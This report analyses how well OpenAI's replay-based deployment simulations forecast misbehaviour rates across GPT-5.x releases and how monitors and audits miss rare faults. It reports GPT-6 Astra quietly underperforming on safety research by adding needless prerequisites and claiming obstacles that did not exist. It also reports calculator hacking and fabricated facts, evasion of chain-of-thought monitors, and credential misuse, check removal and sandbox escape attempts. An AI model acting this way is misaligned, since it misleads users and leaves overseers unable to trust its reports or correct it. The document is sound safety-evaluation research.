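| Claims background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | −1.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | −0.8 |
| Sexual minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | −0.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | −0.1 |
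| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | −0.01 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | +0.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | +0.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | +3.4 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | +6.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
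| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |

The largest success and the largest failure almost cancel out. The differences add up to +64.6, but they would add up to −35.0 without fabricated facts and to +162.0 without lying about tools. A test that depends this heavily on two or three categories could easily miss a moderate advantage. The *p*-value of 0.66 leaves the registered claim unsupported, but it doesn't prove that the old rate is the better forecast.

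### Why a high correlation didn't mean a better forecast

A forecast can have a correlation of 0.91 and still fail to beat the old rate, because the correlation mostly reflects the large differences between categories. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 for evaluation awareness to 322.3 for fabricated facts, a factor of almost 150, while most categories changed by less than a factor of two from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Any forecast that assigns high rates to the common kinds of misbehaviour and low rates to the rare ones will correlate strongly with the outcome, and the old rates already do that.

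The rates in the table show that the replay forecasts and the old rates predicted the GPT-5.4 outcome about equally well. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation with the outcome is 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for the old rates. The median multiplicative error is about 1.5× for both.

Correlation also doesn't measure errors that affect every forecast equally. If every forecast were half the real rate, the correlation would still be a perfect 1.

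Williams and colleagues give two reasons for the result. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so the old rates were hard to improve on as forecasts. The simulation also has some constant bias, which reduces accuracy most where the real rate has barely changed. For concealing uncertainty, the real rate rose from 244.0 to 246.8, but the forecast was 339.0.

They found the replay more useful for categories whose rates changed more. In eight of the 11 categories that changed by 1.5× or more, the replay had a smaller multiplicative error than the old rate. The exceptions were calculator hacking, emotional reliance and mental health. The replay was closer than the old rate in only three of the nine categories that changed less. Compared with the estimates from the Challenging Prompts, the replay was closer in all four categories with large changes and in two of the five with small ones.

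The 8 of 11 result calls for some caution, because singling out the categories that changed most favours the replay. The old rate's error is by definition the size of the change, so these are the categories where the old rate did worst, and almost any other forecast would look better there. But they are also the categories a developer most needs to know about, and carrying the old rate forward can never predict a change.

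The forecasts look less accurate when categories are selected using only what the developer knew in advance. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from the old rate by at least 1.5×. The forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in four of them: lying about tools, confirmation hacking, evaluation awareness and violent wrongdoing. In the other four, assuming no change would have been more accurate.

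Some of those false signals disappear if the developer compares two simulated rates instead of a simulated rate with a real one. The real harassment rate was 56.0 for GPT-5.2, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which looks like a fall of about a third. But the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6, so the two simulated rates were almost the same. The real rate for GPT-5.4 rose slightly, to 63.4.

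## Why some forecasts missed, and what later system cards reported

Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The replay underestimated calculator hacking (using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched) by 21×, extremism by 3.5×, emotional reliance by 3.0×, fabricated facts by 2.5× and claims of real-world experiences by 2.2×. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they make a new model look safer than it is.

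The rate of calculator hacking was forecast to fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled, to 35.2. The rate of fabricated facts was forecast to fall by about half, from 267.7 to 127.2, but it rose to 322.3.

Chance can't explain the calculator miss. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 rests on roughly three flagged replies in a replay of about 200,000 conversations, while the real rate would have produced about 70. Chance may have played a larger part in the extremism miss, where the forecast rests on about two flagged replies and the real rate would have produced nine.

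### Replaying a model on its own conversations

A replay forecast can go wrong because the replay works differently from the real product, or because the old conversations differ from the ones people have with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own and then replayed that too. This gave them three rates for each category:

- r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2), the forecast, from GPT-5.2's old conversations
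- r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4), from GPT-5.4's own conversations
- r(GPT-5.4), the real rate

A gap between the second and third rates points to the replay environment. A gap between the first and second comes from the prefixes, because the model and the software are the same. The forecast's error is the product of the two:

forecast / real rate = [r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) / r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4)] × [r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4) / r(GPT-5.4)]

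If one factor is above 1 and the other is below it, they partly cancel, so a forecast can be close to the real rate despite two sizeable errors. This happened with GPT-5.1 and non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.1 produced 21.3 bad replies per 100,000 on GPT-5's old conversations and 30.4 on its own, while its real rate was 23.6. The old prefixes made the forecast 30% too low and the environment made it 29% too high, which left it only 10% too low.

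Williams and colleagues found that the environment was the main source of the largest errors for GPT-5.4. They calculate that the worst error would have been about 2.5× with a perfect environment.

If old prefixes can account for a factor of 2.5 at most, the environment must account for the rest of the 21× error in calculator hacking, a factor of at least eight. So even on its own conversations, the replayed GPT-5.4 can't have hacked the calculator in more than about four replies per 100,000, compared with 35.2 in real use. The same reasoning doesn't show whether the environment distorted the forecast for fabricated facts, since the whole error there was only 2.5×.

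Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. Their explanation would fit the missed forecast for calculator hacking, because the model can only misuse a browser if the replay provides one in the usual way. But they give no figures for calculator hacking before and after the fix, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

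### GPT-5.2 shows the opposite pattern

OpenAI called the result good news, because it expects a replay environment to be easier to improve than a mismatch between old and new conversations. For GPT-5.2, however, the published rates point to the conversations. Williams and colleagues give all three rates for nine disallowed-content categories, from which the two errors follow (rates per 100,000 replies):

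| Category | GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's conversations (forecast) | GPT-5.2 on its own conversations | Real rate | Error from prefixes | Error from environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.8× | 1.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 4.2× | 1.1× |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 | 2.7× | 1.1× |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 1.9× | 1.2× |
| Violence | 5.6 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 1.7× | 1.2× |
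| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6× | 1.0× |
| Sexual minors | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 1.4× | 1.0× |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 22.3 | 19.7 | 13.2 | 1.1× | 1.5× |

The prefixes caused the larger error in seven of the nine categories. When GPT-5.2 answered its own conversations again, the replay came close to the real rate in almost every category. When it answered GPT-5.1's conversations, the replay missed most of the violent wrongdoing and more than half of the sexual content. The self-harm forecast is based on only two or three flagged replies, but the gaps for violent wrongdoing and sexual content are too large to be due to chance.

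The rates don't show why the conversations mattered so much. Users may have asked GPT-5.2 for different things than they asked GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2's own earlier answers may also have led to more bad ones. A model that goes along with a sexual story in its second reply will probably continue it in its third, but it has less to continue if the prefix contains a refusal from GPT-5.1. The team may also have changed the replay software between the two runs.

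The hope that better engineering will remove the worst errors is based mainly on GPT-5.4. The sexual-content forecast for GPT-5.2 got the direction of change wrong, and a perfect environment would have done little to fix that.

### Rates that drift between releases

Misbehaviour rates also change while the same model stays in use. Williams and colleagues calculated weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out weeks with less than half the usual number of conversations. In the median category, the rate varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next. The categories with the greatest variation differed more between models, so the biggest jumps still tended to come with a new model.

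If the drift comes from changes in what people ask, a forecast should use the most recent conversations available. Some of the conversations behind the GPT-5.4 forecast were three months old when the outcome period began. Williams and colleagues chose a long window to broaden coverage and reduce the influence of any one season. They now think recent traffic might have been better, but they did not test this by making a second set of forecasts from recent conversations alone.

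The drift may have other causes, though, because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in use. If a new system prompt lowered a rate in October, newer prefixes would help only to the extent that they reflected the change.

Chance also makes weekly rates fluctuate. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a category with 5.6 bad replies per 100,000 would average less than one a week, so a single flagged reply after a week with none would look like a surge.

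Still, a developer with as much traffic as OpenAI loses little by sampling from the last week or two before the replay. OpenAI collected 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from a two-week period, so its sample wouldn't have to be smaller.

### Errors that the forecast and the outcome share

None of these comparisons would expose a bad grader, since OpenAI uses the same one for the forecast and for the real rate. The rate a grader reports is

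(share of bad replies it catches) × (true rate) + (share of good replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 replies contain a fabricated fact. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000 will report 45 real cases and about 100 false alarms, or 145 per 100,000 replies. If the next model fabricates just as often but its writing style triggers 1.5 false alarms per 1,000 good replies, the reported rate rises to 195. The developer would see an increase of about a third, and grading traffic after release would seem to confirm it, even though fabrication hasn't become more common.

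Graders can also miss fabricated facts, which they can recognise only if the model's chain of thought reveals them. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip key steps or learn to hide their intent. The forecast and the rate measured after release would then both fall, even though the model was still making things up.

Newer models give some reason to worry about this. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests.

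OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade the monitor, so they don't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary conversations. But they make a fall in the measured rate of fabricated facts harder to interpret, because the model may be fabricating less or admitting it less often.

Developers can partly get around this by creating situations where they already know the truth. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the model tasks that would normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable. A grader then only had to check whether the final message acknowledged the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge it ten times as often as Astra. The test can show whether a drop in the replay rates goes with more honest replies, but it doesn't estimate how often users encounter such failures.

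### Production rates in the system cards

OpenAI has published rates from real or replayed conversations in several system cards, but it has not always gone back to check them:

| Model | Card | Source of the rates | Comparison with real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Real replies in A/B tests | There was no forecast to check |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Replay of GPT-5.2's conversations | Published by Williams and colleagues, with revised forecasts |
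| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Replay of GPT-5.4's conversations | None in the next card, where OpenAI called a fair check infeasible |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Replay of GPT-5.5's conversations | OpenAI said it would give such checks priority in future cards |

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. Graders measured this by reading the chain of thought for large samples of replies from A/B tests.

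Williams and colleagues later found less deception in the same model, GPT-5.2. Across all eight of their categories of misaligned behaviour, at most 0.95% of its replies in production were misaligned, even if no reply belonged to two categories. The samples differ and the definitions may too, so both figures could be correct. But the gap is so large that it would be unwise to compare rates from different cards.

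The replay estimates in the GPT-5.4 card were mostly lower than the rates graders later found. OpenAI used the estimates mainly to look for large deteriorations, and said it would have investigated further if it had found any in the most safety-relevant categories.

### The rise in fabricated facts for GPT-5.5

In the GPT-5.5 replay, some kinds of misalignment were more common than in GPT-5.4 and others were less common. OpenAI suspected that the rise in fabricated facts came from false alarms caused by removing personal details. That would explain the rise only if the removal affected the two models differently.

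If removing names caused equally many false alarms for both models, the rates would be too high, but the difference between them would stay the same. The explanation could still hold if, for instance, GPT-5.5 comments on missing information in its chain of thought more often than GPT-5.4 does.

OpenAI could test whether false alarms explain the rise by having people read a few hundred flagged replies from each model, or by filling the gaps with invented names and running the replay again. It said it would investigate, but the card doesn't include a count of false alarms. Without that count, readers can't tell whether the rise is real, an artefact or a mixture of both. False alarms could also distort the results for categories that appeared to improve, but OpenAI proposed no such correction for those.

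In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warned more generally that its estimates for the model probably had meaningful bias, because replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations had produced different rates from those in real use.

### Simulation against simulation

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) changed how the company reported the forecasts. Of the three models in the card, OpenAI ran the replay only for Sol, the most capable. It replayed conversations from GPT-5.5 through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two simulated rates. This comparison still gives the right relative change if the environment halves the rate for both models, but not if it affects one model more than the other.

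OpenAI forecast about the same amount of disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. Two of the predicted changes were statistically significant. Sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Among the misalignment categories, concealing uncertainty fell by 10% and misrepresenting work completion fell by about 30%. The replay produced no calculator hacking.

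OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing many categories. If it tested about 20 categories, as in the earlier study, it could expect up to two apparent changes even if the models were identical, so some of the four changes it named may be due to chance.

The card also lists some increases in misalignment that OpenAI didn't consider particularly high-risk. OpenAI wrote that fabricated facts were very rare overall and that the grader for them had lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms. This doesn't settle whether removing personal details caused the rise in April.

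To check the environment, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's replay of its own conversations with GPT-5.5's real traffic. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misalignment. OpenAI then calculated how much of this could be noise. If the replay and the real product had the same true rate, the ratio between the two measured rates should fall within this range about 90% of the time:

from exp(−1.645 / √*k*) to exp(1.645 / √*k*), where 1/*k* = 1/(flags in the replay) + 1/(flags in real traffic)

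An error of up to 2.1× could be noise with ten flagged replies on each side, but only up to 1.3× with 100 on each side. By this standard, most of the errors for disallowed content were consistent with chance, but several of those for misalignment were too large for chance to explain.

This check needs only the current model's traffic, so a developer can run it before release, unlike the earlier decomposition. But it can't detect errors from old prefixes. For violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 would have passed easily, with an environment error of 1.1×, even though the forecast was too low by a factor of four.

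### The missing follow-up

The GPT-5.6 card came out 11 weeks after the GPT-5.5 card. By then, OpenAI had GPT-5.5's production rates and could have compared them with the April forecasts. It did not publish that comparison, saying it had changed the simulation too much since April for a fair check.

In April, OpenAI estimated 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5, and in July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of this more than sixfold drop probably came from the new software or graders, because harassment was not among the significant changes when OpenAI replayed both models in July.

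OpenAI was right not to compare rates measured in such different ways, but changing the measurement prevented the last step of its method, which is to run the same graders before and after release. If OpenAI had kept a working copy of the April graders, it could have run them on GPT-5.5's real conversations. It could also have repeated the GPT-5.5 forecast with the new software, using only GPT-5.4's old conversations. That forecast would have been retrospective, like the analyses of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but would have tested the current version of the method on another release.

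OpenAI reports no new replay forecast and no check of the GPT-5.6 forecasts in the disallowed content chapter of that September's GPT-6 Astra card. It relies instead on the Challenging Prompts and other deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment for another purpose, by replaying its employees' work with the coding agent Codex.

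## Finding failures that nobody had listed, and failures that are rare

The replay's automated audit looks for misbehaviour the graders don't cover. Williams and colleagues use written rules to decide whether each finding fits an existing category. If it doesn't, they count it as new only after a separate adjudication.

Whether a new kind of failure is recognized depends as much on the rules for sorting findings as on the search. The category "lying about tools" covers invented tool results, so an adjudicator could file many new forms of deception involving tools under it and conclude that nothing new had turned up.

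### The calculator case

The audit has succeeded once, by finding calculator hacking, a faked web search that first appeared in GPT-5.1. If a user asks what a five-year loan will cost, for example, the model enters the calculation into the browser and presents the result as something it looked up. The figure may be right, but the user believes it comes from a source.

Williams and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the developer wanted. It is the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic during the GPT-5 series. OpenAI wasn't tracking it when GPT-5.1 came out. The team says its audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found the behaviour before release.

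They call this "limited positive evidence" of the audit's sensitivity. It is very limited because the team already knew about the behaviour, which can influence how people instruct an auditor or which findings they take seriously. The behaviour was also fairly common. At GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 22 cases.

One success is also weak evidence of how often the audit would succeed. An audit that found only one new behaviour in five would pass a test like this 20% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only detection rates below 5%. And if the audit and everyone at OpenAI missed some other new behaviour, that miss isn't in the record.

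The audit also depends on the replay reproducing the behaviour. GPT-5.4's replay badly underestimated how common calculator hacking was. If the behaviour had been new in that model, an audit before release would have had to find it from about three replies.

### How common a new fault must be

After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The audit can rule out only kinds common enough to have turned up in the sample. The team had registered a method for calculating that minimum frequency.

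Suppose that a new kind of misbehaviour has a true prevalence of θ, and that the sample contains *N* replies. The sample will contain *N*θ cases on average, but the actual number, *K*, varies by chance. The team assumed that the audit finds any kind that occurs at least 10 times. The chance of missing one is then the chance of fewer than 10 occurrences:

P(*K* < 10) = Σ C(*N*, *k*) × θ^*k* × (1 − θ)^(*N* − *k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 9

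where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies out of *N*.

The team allowed for up to 10 new kinds and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them. The chance of missing at least one can't be greater than the 10 separate chances added together, so it is enough to keep each below 0.5%. The threshold is the lowest θ that achieves this. For 700,000 replies, the formula gives:

| Average number of cases | Prevalence per 100,000 | Chance of fewer than 10 cases |
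|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 46% |
| 15 | 2.14 | 7% |
| 20 | 2.86 | 0.5% |

The threshold is therefore about 20 expected cases, or 2.86 per 100,000 replies. A new fault just below that rate could still occur more than 28,000 times per billion replies.

This calculation applies to traffic after release. The GPT-5.4 forecast replayed only about 200,000 conversations, in which a failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000 would be expected to appear 20 times. Five of the 20 categories on OpenAI's list, including self-harm and extremism, were rarer than that in GPT-5.4's real traffic. If those categories had been new, an audit of the replay would not have reliably found them.

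The calculation's weakest assumption is that the audit never misses a fault that occurs 10 times in 700,000, or once in 70,000. If the auditor had a 10% chance of recognising each case, it would miss all ten about 35% of the time, assuming the misses were independent. The true chance is probably higher, because whatever makes one case hard to recognise is likely to make the others hard too.

### What the monitors missed in GPT-6 Astra

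An automated search can miss a failure even when there are plenty of cases to find. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra sometimes worked less effectively on AI safety research without telling the user. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI researchers noticed the model adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, and in most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform.

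The first reports date from 20 August, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news article from IT之家. One researcher was using Astra to evaluate sabotage by models. The project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist for the safety version and 16% for the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, showed essentially no gap.

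OpenAI then removed groups of attempts to see what accounted for the six-point gap. IT之家 gives the results:

| Attempts removed | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also those where the chain of thought states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those where it expresses even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A monitor that flagged only refusals and stated decisions would therefore have missed most of the effect. Ethical doubt is a better clue, but it is not misbehaviour, so a monitor that flagged every doubt would raise many false alarms.

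The pattern suggests excessive caution, which OpenAI considers the simplest explanation. Adding an instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or strategically obstruct safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the model's chain of thought. The gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, and OpenAI hasn't established why.

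The behaviour wasn't rare among the tasks it affected. When employees used Codex, Astra stated in its chain of thought a decision to silently withhold help in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. The first rate is 250 per 100,000, nearly 90 times the audit's threshold. The real rate may be higher, because the experiment found underperformance without any stated decision.

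This case makes it hard to believe that the audit has perfect recall, although it doesn't test the audit directly. The monitors were watching agents at work, not searching ChatGPT replies for new categories, and safety research makes up a much smaller share of ordinary traffic. But mediocre code looks the same whether the model lacked the skill or held back, and an auditor that reads one reply at a time has nothing to compare it with. OpenAI could confirm the fault only by comparing matched tasks. A developer could add such comparisons to a replay by changing a task's apparent purpose and keeping its content the same, but someone must first suspect that the purpose matters.

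Counting known faults can even give the opposite impression. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true, because a model can acquire a fault that the monitors don't detect while improving on all the faults they do.

OpenAI had some warning. At Astra's launch in September, the news site Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, first author on the deployment simulation study, was "very worried" that the model was sabotaging safety work it disliked. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that it would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The problem may continue in later models. The two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to OpenAI's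 system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Failures too rare for the sample

Even a perfect auditor can't find a failure that never occurs in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. In a replay of 1 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

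The developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once, and 200 million to expect twenty cases, the number used to set the audit's threshold.

The team suggests that future versions could oversample conversations where failures are more likely and then correct for the bias. As an invented example, suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky. The model fails in 1 in 2,000 of these and almost never in the rest. A random sample of 200,000 would include 2,000 risky conversations and about one failure. If the developer instead replays 100,000 risky and 100,000 ordinary conversations, it can expect 50 failures, all in the risky group. It then gives each group its true share of the traffic:

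0.01 × (50 / 100,000) + 0.99 × (0 / 100,000) = 0.5 per 100,000

The estimate is now much less noisy if the classifier is good. But even if we find no failures in 100,000 ordinary conversations, their failure rate could still be up to about 3 per 100,000, six times the total estimate. If the classifier misses one dangerous kind of conversation, most of the real failures could be in the group that looks safe.

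OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select useful data for safety evaluations. It could do the sorting needed for oversampling.

### Making the model fail more often

A developer can also oversample bad replies to a single prompt. A model chooses each word partly by chance, so a prompt it refuses nearly every time may occasionally get a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals. When the model always chose its most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

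Ten thousand replies per prompt is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling, a method that makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so:

1. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples. Adding the average difference back while the model writes produces an unsafe version that is more willing to comply.
2. They sample replies from this version, and a judge model labels the harmful ones.
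3. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the total number of replies.

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 200 / 1,000 × 1 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 1,000 replies directly from the original model would probably have found no harmful ones.

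Because weighting requires two models whose replies overlap, Angell and colleagues alter the original model only slightly. They can also mix the original model's word choices with those of the unsafe version, or switch back to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

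They also found that rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about one in a million to 19% after an innocent paraphrase. A handful of test prompts can therefore be very misleading, which is an argument for replaying many real conversations.

The smallest estimates are hard to trust, since the check used only 10,000 replies per prompt, too few to confirm a probability of one in a million. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but most outsiders don't. So far it has been tested only on small models that don't write a chain of thought, with one message per conversation.

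Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even rarer outputs by making the problem much simpler. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers and asked how often random text would make a model choose one particular next word. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

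One approach searches for inputs that produce the word and reweights them. The other doesn't need to find any such inputs. Its main version splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, that gives 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the word. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and searching for inputs did best.

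That ranking depends on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton's score doesn't work when an estimate is zero, so they adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used a score that can handle zeros. It found that searching for inputs often returned zero for the rarest events, while recombining internal activity tended to give estimates that were too high. The paper's own method, which moves towards the rare event in a series of less demanding steps, often did better when both kinds of error counted equally, but recombining internal activity could do better when underestimates counted much more. For a catastrophic failure, a developer may reasonably prefer an overestimate to an estimate of zero.

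### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of prompts to estimate the risk in a much larger one. For each prompt in the sample, they measure the probability that the model will produce the bad output. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability among, say, 100 times as many prompts.

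They expect the highest probabilities to follow a regular pattern, based on a branch of statistics used for record values such as floods. If *p* is the probability for the worst prompt among *n*, then −log *p* shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so −log₁₀ *p* has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking by a third each time gives 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, a probability of about 1 in 460, and 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, or about 1 in 60.

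The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this mainly with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

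A factor of ten is coarse, but a replay that finds no failures can't distinguish a rate of one in ten million from one in a billion. The forecast also rests on only ten prompts, so it depends on which ones happen to be in the sample. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source, so their results don't show what happens when users change what they ask. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. Angell and colleagues offer their method as a replacement for that shortcut.

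Williams and colleagues cite work by Wu, Angell and Jones as offering possible ways to estimate rare risks, but they haven't combined any of it with deployment simulation. A replay normally produces one reply per prefix, so a developer would have to sample many more replies to the riskiest prefixes. Old prefixes may also fail to trigger a danger that comes from a new tool or ability, however the developer samples them. All these methods also require the developer to define the failure in advance, so they can't replace an audit for failures that nobody has thought of.

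### Searching for failures on purpose

In adversarial auditing, AI agents build situations that might make a model misbehave. OpenAI gives these agents considerable computing power to change tasks and environments, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to get out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

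The agents can create conditions that never occur in old conversations, without putting users at risk. OpenAI also checks whether its safeguards would detect and contain the failures the agents provoke.

Developers can't use the results to estimate how often users will encounter such failures. If an agent succeeds on its 300th attempt, the 1 in 300 measures how good the agent is at searching. Importance sampling can correct for a biased search because developers can calculate how likely each reply was under both versions of the model. But nobody knows how likely a real user is to create a situation that an agent has invented. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare ever to matter, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

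A developer can still use a failure found by the search to improve the forecast, by writing a grader for it and running the grader on replies already simulated. If the grader finds 40 cases in 200,000 replies, the failure's estimated prevalence is 20 per 100,000. If it finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000.

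## Whether models take replayed conversations for tests

A replayed conversation starts with messages from a real person, so it should contain fewer signs of a test than a task a developer made up. But it still differs from real use in several ways, any of which a candidate model could take as a sign that it is being tested. An older model wrote the earlier replies, OpenAI has removed personal details, and the tools may behave differently from the ones in ChatGPT.

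### Three ways to measure it

The most direct method is to give a model a complete transcript and ask whether the conversation came from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues used this kind of question in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), and later studies adopted their approach. It measures detection, meaning whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked. It doesn't show whether the model made this distinction unprompted while it was working.

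Researchers can also measure spoken awareness, which means the model brings up the subject itself in its chain of thought. A monitor, which works like a grader, searches the chain of thought for statements such as "this looks like a test". Williams and colleagues were interested in awareness of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. As they expected, they found no spoken awareness of this kind in tests of ability, such as maths problems.

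Metagaming is a broader measure. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. A model that obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it never considers whether it is in a test. A metagaming model can also be wrong about what the graders want.

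If a user asks for a program that sorts dates and the model's chain of thought mentions that hidden checks might include leap years, the model is metagaming, but it hasn't mentioned an alignment test. If the user had pasted the request from a programming course, a detector might label this real conversation a test.

The measures disagree in practice too. Williams and colleagues applied all three to GPT-5.2's transcripts from a range of existing tests, including these four:

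| Test | Labelled a test by the detector | Spoken awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-document verification | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
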